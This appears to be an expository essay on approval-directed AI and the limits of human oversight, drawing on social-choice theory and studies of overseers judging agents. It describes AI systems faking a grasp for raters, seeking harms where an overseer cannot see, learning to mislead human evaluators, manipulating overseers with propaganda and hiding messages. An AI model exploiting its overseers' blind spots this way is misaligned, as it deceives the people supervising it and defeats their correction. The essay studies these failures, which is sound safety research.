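Treating the outcomes as plain facts doesn't remove the difficulty, because the −50 summarises what the owner expects to follow from losing the lease, such as legal fees and perhaps a move to another office. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, agrees with the criticism that outcomes in Savage's theory are final only by convention, since each one could be broken down into further uncertain prospects.

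In Christiano's design, B earns a point when a challenge is appropriate, so it has a reason to mention the lease. This guards against a flattering description, but B can't mention everything. Miller's dissertation on act-descriptions starts from the claim that any action has infinitely many true descriptions. To choose among them, B needs to know what matters to the operator and to put it in terms the operator understands.

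### Smaller steps

If the descriptions that extend furthest into the future contain the most forecasts, the overseer could rate very small steps instead. Two people who disagree about almost everything can agree that a program has deleted a file. A small step also has fewer effects to think about.

Christiano sees another advantage in rating the steps of an agent's own reasoning. An agent that simply maximises approval might look for actions that Hugh, the overseer, would overrate because he doesn't understand them. If Hugh's approval also governs how the agent thinks, it won't search for such actions, because he would disapprove of the search.

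But as the steps get smaller, it becomes harder to tell from their descriptions why they matter. Christiano, for example, thinks it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build a system that can explain why a particular motor action suits the situation. An operator could watch the flight instead, but would then be rating an outcome rather than the actions.

Approval stops making sense for the smallest steps. A program moves a number from one register, a storage slot in the processor, to another because that is its next instruction. It can't first work out whether Hugh would approve, because doing so would also require moving numbers between registers. Arbital notes that the lowest-level steps of goal-directed programs also just follow the code.

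The owner of the shared folder would run into trouble long before that point. Suppose the assistant replaces its command with 3,000 separate deletions. The owner understands "delete scan_0217.pdf" but has no more reason to refuse that deletion than any of the others, even if the file is the lease. If the owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving each step, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. Each mistake may do less damage than wrongly approving the whole command, but losing one file can still be serious.

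Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps that he rates highly will add up to behaviour he would approve of. But this requires Hugh to rate each deletion by what all the deletions amount to, so he still needs the wider description. Smaller steps make it easier to agree on what the AI is doing, but judging what they do together still takes a world model.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

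When there are several overseers, they can agree on an action because they disagree about everything else. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either could back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If a man puts his chance of winning at $p$, fighting is worth

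$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-5) = 6p - 5$$

to him, which is above 0 only if $p$ is more than 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, fighting is worth 0.1 to each of them, so both vote for the duel.

The two men's chances of winning the duel can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them overestimates his own. They agree to fight only because of that mistake, and an AI that did whatever both men approved of would load the pistols for them.

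Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. His example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and they are glad. The others treasure that way of life, but they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Everyone therefore agrees to the bridge, which is the condition an international organisation has set for building it.

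Mongin thinks this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge. If the organisation relies only on people's preferences and their reasons for them, it finds opposing reasons. It has no reason to reject the bridge either.

Such cases aren't rare in Savage's theory. Mongin shows that two people who assign different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

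### Combining beliefs and values separately

Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker rule for when society should follow its members. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Under their rule, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society should be indifferent too. The rule doesn't cover the duel, because the two men disagree about who will win.

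Suppose that society, like each of its members, has probabilities and utilities and maximises expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that society obeys the rule if and only if

$$P_0(E) = \sum_i v_i P_i(E) \quad \text{and} \quad u_0(x) = \sum_i w_i u_i(x)$$

where $P_0$ and $u_0$ are society's probabilities and utilities, $P_i$ and $u_i$ are those of person $i$, and the weights $v_i$ add up to 1. Society's beliefs are therefore a weighted combination of its members' beliefs, and its utilities are a weighted combination of theirs.

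The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so society must be indifferent too. Society therefore also gives the event a probability of 50%. Since events can be divided as finely as necessary, Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to show that society's probability for any event is a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. It then follows from an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes agreed probabilities, that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

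With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and values either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the duel is worth −2 and society prefers to call it off. If the first man's beliefs and wishes have nine times the weight of the second's, society gives him a 78% chance of winning. It values his victory at 0.4 and his death at −4.4, so the duel is worth 0.78 × 0.4 − 0.22 × 4.4 = −0.66. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

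They compare the duel with an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that more closely resembles a panel of overseers. Every expert on a panel may prefer option $a$ to option $b$, even though their average probabilities and average utilities together favour $b$. Raiffa thought it better to go by the averages.

Developers who followed Raiffa would have to ask each overseer for forecasts separately from values. This would prevent the duel, but it would give up the main attraction of approval, which is that nobody has to write down the 1, the 0 and the −5. It would also require a common list of states and outcomes, because an overseer who lacks the concept of some event has no probability for it to include in the average.

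Overseers can also agree on a probability and all be badly wrong. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew white answers 10%, the chance that the other person also drew white. If both drew white, both answer 10%, and any weighted average of their answers is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can tell from those answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

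*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly criticizes Gilboa and colleagues' rule because it can require society to follow a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. It adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule would already know enough to pool their information. In Mongin's example, the two people can do this without a planner. Once they hear each other's answers, each works out what the other saw and changes their mind. A panel of overseers might likewise do better to compare ratings before a final vote, at least when their mistakes are prediction errors.

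### Settling a case without settling the reasons

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, defends agreeing on cases while disagreeing about principles. In what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, people agree on a result and a modest explanation for it but leave the deeper reasons open. For example, some people support a law protecting endangered species because they think we have obligations to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because obscure species may provide medicines.

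Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by what offenders deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but there was no evidence linking detailed differences in punishment to prevention. The commission adopted neither theory and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

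Some of Sunstein's reasons for approving of this would apply to a busy panel of overseers. Judges have to decide many cases quickly, and most have neither the time nor the ability to develop a complete theory. A general theory of free speech or property is also likely to be too crude for the variety of things people value. Someone who loses a case decided on narrow grounds loses only that case, and their deeper convictions may prevail in another. Views can change as new facts and arguments appear. Sunstein adds that people often know something is true, such as that snow melts, without knowing exactly why.

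He doesn't claim that agreement makes a decision right. The Sentencing Commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past sentences. He also thinks it is appropriate to challenge people's deepest commitments when those commitments rest on demonstrable errors of fact or logic. That would include the duellists' commitments if someone could demonstrate which of them was wrong.

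The reasons for protecting a species can all be true together, unlike the duellists' beliefs. But Mongin objects even to some agreements that involve no conflict of belief. In another version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group likes only the first effect and the other likes only the second, but each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin says an outside observer still has no reason to endorse the bridge without deciding which group is right.

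Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, are more permissive about differences in taste, because tastes can't be wrong. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, both gain by swapping. When the outcome is uncertain, they test whether any single belief, if everyone held it, would lead everyone to make the same choice.

The duel fails this test. The first man fights only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if the first man's chance is below 1/6, so no shared belief would satisfy both. An investment in a start-up company can pass, even if the founder thinks the company has a 90% chance of success and the investor thinks 30%. Suppose the investor puts in $1 million, which is lost if the company fails, and gets half of a $10 million profit if it succeeds. The deal is worthwhile for the investor at any chance of success above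 1/6, and the founder risks nothing, so both would still agree to it if they shared a belief of, say, 50%.

Mongin's stricter standard seems too demanding for the people who will live with the bridge. If they all know what it will do and all want it, they can reasonably build it without agreeing on why. But an AI that learns from their vote is closer to Mongin's observer, because it has to decide what the vote implies about other projects. The two groups would disagree about a road that ended the old way of life without helping the poor, and their vote on the bridge doesn't settle whether to build that road.

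### When a vote hides a disagreement about what exists

The test for start-ups and duels can identify conflicting forecasts only if people already agree on which possibilities to take seriously. Suppose somebody adds a state in which both duellists survive and become lifelong friends, worth 10 to each. If both men were nearly certain of this state, both would fight, so the duel now passes the test. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge this problem, using a similar example in which the added state guarantees everyone eternal bliss.

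Some disagreements about what exists can be treated as disagreements about probability. A skeptic who understands what a ghost is supposed to be can put the chance that a house contains one at 0.1%, and a believer can put it at 90%. They can then look for evidence, or at least average their numbers. This works less well when people divide up the same facts differently.

Suppose two clinicians, Nora and Tom, oversee an AI that plans treatment for depression. They hold the two views that Demski contrasted. Nora thinks of depression as a single hidden condition, and Tom as a set of problems. Both approve a plan to improve a patient's sleep, Nora because it relieves a symptom and Tom because it removes one of the problems that keep the others going. They can vote without settling their disagreement, and this does no harm because both consider better sleep a benefit and the plan does nothing else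 that either would object to.

The AI then proposes to end treatment for a patient whose sleep, mood and other problems have all cleared up. Tom agrees, because nothing is left to treat. Nora refuses, because the condition may still be there. Relapse rates among such patients could settle part of the argument. But even if a patient never relapsed, Nora could say that the condition had been present for a time without causing problems, which would make no sense to Tom. An AI that had learned only from their earlier votes could have extended them to either answer.

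Voters who are settling only the case at hand can safely leave their disagreement about concepts unresolved, provided that the action is acceptable on each person's own view of the world and doesn't depend on beliefs that can't all be true. Sunstein's judges can often do this because new cases come back to them or to other judges. But an AI trained on approvals is meant to handle most new cases without asking, so the disagreement matters as soon as the AI considers an action that the overseers would rate differently because their concepts differ. The overseers may not be able to foresee this, even from a long record of unanimous votes.

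Developers could look for these disagreements in advance by asking overseers to rate cases where their reasons would lead to different answers, such as the patient who has recovered. But to think of that case, someone has to understand both Nora's idea of depression and Tom's.

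## Whether the failures match those of a badly specified goal

An AI trained on the votes of Nora and Tom, the two clinicians, may inherit their unresolved disagreement about what depression is. That could still be less harmful than a mistake in stating a goal. Even if approval carries over all of an overseer's concepts, designers would have good reason to prefer it to specifying a goal if its failures are milder or easier to notice.

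### The apathetic overseer

In his 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano says that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully". He imagines that Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and looks at proposed actions only superficially. An AI whose goal was a flawed version of Hugh's values would pursue that goal aggressively and would have a reason to hide the flaw from him. An agent that predicts Hugh's careless ratings would behave half-heartedly. Christiano expects Hugh to notice this quickly, unless he deliberately approved actions that concealed it.

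He expects several other mistakes to be similarly mild. An agent that misunderstands what Hugh wants will probably be inert rather than malicious. Even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

Christiano's main exception is an agent whose designers accidentally specified the wrong overseer. If that overseer were rational and had its own aims, it would approve actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the bug and fix it. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, since a failed attempt to describe Hugh probably won't describe another mind of the same ability.

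How mild the failure is depends on what Hugh's careless ratings have in common. If the email assistant's owner gives every draft 0.5, the assistant has no reason to prefer any of them. But if the owner skims each draft and approves whatever is short and polite, the assistant learns to write short, polite emails, including ones that promise things the owner can't deliver. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, one participant admitted to often approving them without much thought when in a rush, a kind of apathy that favours whatever the agent proposes.

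### Small errors in rewards and approvals

In his 2020 exchange with Ngo, Shah made the related claim that small errors in a reward function can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, while small errors in approval rarely do. Most simple rewards give a far-sighted agent a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it collect more reward. Approval gives it such a reason only if the overseer thinks those actions are right. Shah's example was an AI that learned to go in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game. He thought a person rating its actions would not have approved.

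Ngo replied that the overseer in his example, who wants berries, will also approve of gaining resources if she forecasts well, because resources lead to berries. Shah answered that she would disapprove if she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo thought that anyone who could notice this while giving approvals could also notice it while giving rewards, and change the rewards. He accepted that most ways of giving approval might be safe, but saw no advantage in this if none of the safe ones could train an AI to do what people want.

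Alex Turner, another safety researcher, agreed with Shah. He compared an AI that gets a reward when Turner has a fun day with one that takes the actions he expects to lead to a fun adventure. He thought the first would take over the world and that he wouldn't have much fun. For the second to take over, many approvals, each predicted more or less separately, would have to combine into a dangerous policy. He thought this could happen but was not convinced it would.

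Ngo denied that the approvals were separate, because Turner would judge every action by whether it led to a fun adventure. As an invented example, suppose a takeover needs ten approvals, and the overseer has a 5% chance of wrongly giving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all ten is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. But if there is a 1% chance that the overseer holds a false belief that makes all ten actions look good, the chance of a takeover is at least 1%.

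Ngo thinks the size of the error in the process that produces the ratings matters, not the number of ratings it affects. He described an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, the propaganda in her own prediction sways her, and she rates the paragraph more highly. If she can't predict that much detail, she also can't reward good plans that depend on such detail.

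Turner replied that manipulating an overseer isn't the same as seeking power. Ngo thought that an overseer training a capable agent would have to reward actions for helping to reach valuable states, and that gaining power often helps. Demski thought that independent errors in separate judgements would be fine, but that an error that spreads through many judgements would be as bad as an error in ordinary reinforcement learning.

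If Hugh is distracted for a moment, he may get one rating wrong, but a false belief about the world, or a concept that doesn't fit a new case, can lead him to make the same mistake in every rating that relies on it. The more approval depends on the overseer's world model, the less reassuring Turner's argument is.

Shah's claim still has some force, because a shared error can cause a catastrophe only if it makes a catastrophic action look good. An owner who wrongly thinks that everyone likes elaborate courtesy will approve many bad emails, but that belief won't lead them to approve a takeover. But a single mistaken approval is enough to cause some harms, such as the loss of the only copy of the lease.

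### When the agent looks for high ratings

By 2022 Turner had become much more critical of approval-directed agents. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. Only the second has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Similarly, an agent that searches for the highest-rated action is also searching for the overseer's mistakes.

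The problem grows with the number of actions the agent considers. Suppose all the actions are equally good, and the overseer's ratings contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated action is then overrated on average by about 1.5 if there are ten actions, about 3.2 if there are 1,000, and about 4.9 if there are a million.

Turner thought the danger was slight if the agent had only a few actions to choose from, but serious if an action could be anything describable in three paragraphs of English. He proposed training AI systems to care about the thing itself, such as diamonds, instead of someone's evaluation of it.

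Shah replied that this could go wrong too. Someone training an AI to value diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for producing them, and end up with an AI that wants pictures. He also thought an overseer only had to be reliable enough that the agent couldn't exploit the remaining errors. On this view, designers who try to instil a goal directly still depend on a person recognising good behaviour during training.

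### Refusing good actions

The overseer may reject a good action because it is unfamiliar. If the medieval farmer mistakes a change to wheat seed for sorcery and rejects it, he misses out on a disease-resistant crop but is no worse off than before the AI proposed it. This is close to the graceful failure that Christiano describes. A badly specified goal can also leave an AI inert, as when there are no atoms tagged 6 for the diamond maximizer to count. But an AI with a sound measure of success can keep a good strategy that nobody understands, as Go programs do, while an approval-directed agent has to give it up.

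Refusal can do serious harm, since the farmer may starve if disease destroys the old wheat. The mistake is also hard to notice, because the farmer never sees the harvest the new seed would have produced. Christiano's expectation that people will correct mistakes by trial and error is less convincing when they never try the alternative.

People supervising current agents sometimes refuse what they don't expect. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users of websites and apps, for example through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent, largely because they often stopped the task if the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. Caution helped here because unexpected behaviour was often a sign of trouble.

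### Approving bad actions that look good

An overseer can also approve a bad action because it looks good. Reward hacking is the counterpart when the AI is rewarded for outcomes. In both cases, the AI can learn to make the error reliably, and the overseer may see only success.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example, from work on RLHF by Christiano and others with DeepMind. The method worked well for a simulated backflip, which took about 900 choices between clips and less than an hour of a person's time. But a simulated robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

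Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat such cases as mistaken beliefs about what the AI did. In their model, a piece of behaviour has features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". If $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present, $\epsilon_\omega$ how strongly the person believes it is present, and $R_\omega$ how much the person likes it, then the rating is too high by

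$$\sum_\omega (\epsilon_\omega - \lambda_\omega)\,R_\omega$$

For the robot hand, $\lambda$ is 0 and $\epsilon$ is 1, so the person gives full credit for a grasp that never happened. The white lines correct $\epsilon$ without having to change what the person means by grasping.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes an overseer with a permanent blind spot. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid that contains a diamond, worth 1, and a ghost, worth −1. The overseer can identify only some diamonds and ghosts, and the agent can tell which ones. In the simplest training method, the agent loses 1 for reaching a ghost that the overseer can identify and gains 1 for reaching any other ghost or any diamond.

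The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts otherwise, because a reward is worth less the more steps it takes to reach. At a discount of 3% per step, which Cloud and colleagues used when scoring the agents, an unidentified ghost two steps away is worth $0.97^2$, or 0.94, in training, while a diamond six steps away is worth only $0.97^6$, or 0.83.

This result differs from Christiano's lackadaisical agent because the training gave full credit for whatever the overseer couldn't see. When the researchers instead discarded every run whose ending the overseer couldn't identify, the agent failed to learn the task. An overseer's ignorance can therefore produce either a harmful agent or a useless one, depending on how the training handles doubtful cases.

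Cloud and colleagues' own method uses the cases the overseer can identify to train one part of the neural network to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts. They then use only the diamond part. With oversight of 5% of squares, this did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) calls the original experiment a toy setting and extends the method to reinforcement learning on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using monitors with systematic blind spots. The method still needs someone to recognise the bad behaviour in some cases.

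### People misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human-like ratings makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with rewards based either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they first watched how people checked programs. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

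They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which came from before training and which from after.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
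|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs became barely more correct, if at all. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. They weren't simply making less effort, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research.

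Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The code cut each passage so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The automated judges that supplied the rewards had no access to the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The truncation was milder in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

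Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the model and the judge the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, although accuracy then stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the tests with people or try the other two rewards.

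The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence about what can happen when the judge lacks the facts. The people in Wen and colleagues' study did approve more wrong answers after the training. The correction worked partly by giving the judge what it had been missing, which, as with the robot hand, was information rather than a new concept.

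### How well people judge current agents

More recent studies ask people to check the work of AI agents that write code or use a computer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a defect with no outward sign. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

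In interviews before the experiment, people said they checked less after an AI had been right several times. One person started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews support Christiano's view that people respond to mistakes they notice, but also suggest that an AI's successes can make people less likely to notice its next mistake.

Professional developers use similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers struggle to review agent-written code and that some treat test results as a guarantee of correctness. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass this kind of check.

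*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, people worked with the agent. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In another task, the agent's log showed that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the person believed the log, although the cart contained only two.

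The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

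That last result matters for approval, because rating an agent's steps is supposed to be safer than rating its results. A list of steps can look sensible even when the agent made a mistake in carrying one out. The studies show that people still overrate the work of recent agents. But they are small, and because none trained an agent on people's verdicts, they don't show how far an agent would learn to exploit this.

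### Ratings with no settled meaning

A rating can also fail because the overseer's concept doesn't apply to the case. For example, the ratings of the laboratory crystal and the graphite-filled stone depended on which description the overseer heard.

With an outcome-based goal, somebody has to apply a written definition to a case its author never imagined. If the definition of a diamond mentions only the arrangement of atoms, an AI that maximises diamonds may fill the world with laboratory crystals, even if the author would have rejected the first one. Approval lets the overseer decide about that first crystal, but an agent that predicts the overseer's decision instead of asking for it may extend the concept in a way the overseer would reject. If it acts on that prediction many times, the harm may be as great as under the written definition.

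This failure is also harder to detect than approval of a bad action. A developer can compare ratings of programs with the results of thorough tests, but there is no correct answer to compare with a rating of the laboratory crystal. Lang and Forré's formula doesn't cover the case either, because it assumes that every feature has a definite strength, $\lambda_\omega$, in everything the AI does.

No experiment described here isolates this failure. The robot either grasped the object or didn't, each square held a diamond or a ghost, and Wen and colleagues scored people against known answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide the nearest evidence. They found that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and often changed as they worked with the agent, so the researchers adjusted their scoring accordingly. But people may have changed their standards because they learned new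 facts or realised what they wanted, not because their concepts failed.

To isolate the failure, researchers could give raters unlimited time and every fact about an unfamiliar case, and check that they all made the same predictions. If the ratings still changed with the order of the descriptions, a lack of information couldn't be the reason. The researchers could then train several agents on ratings of familiar cases only, and see whether the agents all treated the unfamiliar case the same way.

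## Whether telling the overseer what the AI knows closes the gap

People stopped overrating the robot hand once white lines in the scene helped them judge depth. A more general remedy would be to give the overseer everything the AI knows before asking for a rating. If Christiano is right that judging an action requires only what the AI knows, this should be enough.

### Errors the AI can't foresee

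Arbital's *Informed oversight* (2016) describes what such an overseer has to achieve. An overseer B wants an agent A to take actions that are good according to a utility function $U$, and rewards each action $y$ with a rating $B(y)$. If the rating is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A, then A makes the same choice whether it looks for high ratings or for good actions. Christiano wrote about this requirement as "adequate oversight" and "informed oversight".

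"Efficient" here means roughly that A can't predict the direction of B's errors. If $\mathbb{E}_A$ is A's expectation, given everything A has observed and worked out, and the rating is B's own expectation of $U(y)$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathbb{E}_B[U(y)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$$

for every action A might take.

The choice between two boxes met this condition when the overseer had all the AI's evidence. The general proof is short. Suppose both parties start from the same prior $P$, the AI has evidence $e$, and the overseer has evidence $h$, which includes $e$. Then

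$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[U \mid h] \,\big|\, e\big] &= \sum_h P(h \mid e) \sum_u u\,P(u \mid h) \\ &= \sum_u u \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,P(u \mid h, e) \\ &= \sum_u u\,P(u \mid e) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid e]\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the AI's forecast of the overseer's estimate, averaged over everything the overseer might have seen. The second line replaces $P(u \mid h)$ with $P(u \mid h, e)$, which changes nothing because $h$ already includes $e$. The last line is the AI's own estimate, which follows from the law of iterated expectations.

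The proof uses the same $P$ for the AI's forecast and the overseer's estimate, so it can fail if their priors differ. Suppose a courteous email is worth 1 to its sender if the colleague likes courtesy and −1 if the colleague hears sarcasm, while sending nothing is worth 0. The email assistant initially assigns a 50% chance to the colleague hearing sarcasm, and its owner assigns 10%. Both then see the same curt replies to earlier polite messages. Someone who hears sarcasm is four times as likely to send each reply as someone who likes courtesy.

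| Replies both have seen | Assistant's chance of sarcasm | Assistant's value for the draft | Owner's chance of sarcasm | Owner's value for the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 10% | 0.80 |
| One | 80% | −0.60 | 31% | 0.38 |
| Two | 94% | −0.88 | 64% | −0.28 |

After one reply, the assistant and its owner have the same evidence, and an assistant that knows its owner's prior can predict the rating of 0.38 exactly. If it follows approval, it sends an email that it expects to go badly. After the second reply, the owner rejects the draft too. Their beliefs move in the same direction because they agree on what a curt reply indicates. The owner's mistake is a prediction error, and more of the same evidence corrects it.

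### An equation with one side missing

The proof also assumes that both parties assign probabilities to $U$. Suppose the overseer's utility is $u(X_H)$, where $X_H$ are the latent variables in the overseer's model, and the AI's model contains different variables, $X_A$. The AI can still compute $\mathbb{E}_A[\mathbb{E}_H[u(X_H)]]$, which is only a forecast of a number the overseer will say, but it can't compute $\mathbb{E}_A[u(X_H)]$, because its model gives no probabilities for $X_H$. The condition for adequate oversight is then neither true nor false, because its right-hand side is undefined.

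A translation $g$ from the AI's variables to the overseer's would supply the missing side, $\mathbb{E}_A[u(g(X_A))]$, but the result depends on which translation is used. Box A holds the laboratory crystal, and box B holds the old, partly graphite stone. A high rating for box A is accurate if $g$ classifies stones by structure, since the crystal then counts as a diamond, but badly wrong if $g$ classifies them by origin. More facts about the stones wouldn't settle which translation to use.

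The assistant and its owner each had an estimate of the same quantity, and evidence brought the estimates closer. With the stones, the AI has a forecast of the overseer's rating, but it has no estimate of its own to compare with that forecast until somebody chooses $g$.

### Thoughts the overseer hasn't had

Even if the AI and the overseer share variables, a prior and all the evidence, the gap may remain, because the proof assumes that both draw every conclusion their evidence supports. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent finds a solution to a Sudoku puzzle and submits part of it. The overseer is smarter and can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match the part it was given, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any full solution.

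In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. It can't tell which pictures contain one, so it has to give them all the same score. A comment on the entry points out an important difference from the Sudoku example, where the agent can justify its answer by showing the rest of the solution and the overseer can demand that it do so. With the pictures, there can be a short proof that a message is present, but not that it is absent. The overseer therefore needs a way to get arguments against an action, and the agent that chose the action has little reason to offer them.

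The overseer could examine the AI's reasoning as well as its action. Suppose an AI is asked for an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer can't search every book, but might find the source in the AI's calculations. Arbital notes that this requires the overseer to understand something about how the AI's mind works.

Amplification and debate are two ways to give the overseer the thoughts they are missing. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants, which split them further until a person can check each piece. In debate, a second AI is rewarded for finding flaws in the first one's answer, so it has a reason to name the copied book. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) argues that both seem to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. Some reasoning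 might work well even if people can't understand it.

Christiano needed a definition of "better informed" that covered conclusions as well as evidence. Suppose that we have expectations $\mathbb{E}$ and are comparing an overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$, with an AI's, $\mathbb{E}^2$. The overseer's beliefs dominate the AI's if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \,\big|\, \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

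for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, if we learn that the overseer expects about $x$ and the AI expects about $y$, we expect about $x$. Suppose such an overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of how good the action is. When the AI picks one action over another to get a higher reward, the overseer expects the chosen action to be better, and so do we. Learning the AI's beliefs as well wouldn't change our minds.

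Domination depends on who is judging. Christiano says a debate judged by Alice can't meet his standard from his own point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. His approach also requires a language for asking about $X$, and an AI's knowledge may not be expressed in that language.

One of Christiano's examples is a program that makes predictions by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation implies a great deal about them, but only in terms of atoms. To be better informed than the program, the overseer has to search for "bridging" hypotheses that connect facts about atoms with facts about people. He hopes that the overseer can recognise a correct hypothesis because it explains things the overseer already knows, and that finding it won't be much harder than finding the physics was.

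A program could forecast the stock market by finding a large table of numbers that satisfies certain constraints and reading off one entry. People can easily learn to trust that entry from its record of past forecasts. The other entries may also encode accurate beliefs about the world, but nobody has labelled them, and it is hard to work out what they refer to. So on Christiano's account, becoming informed includes finding a way to translate those entries.

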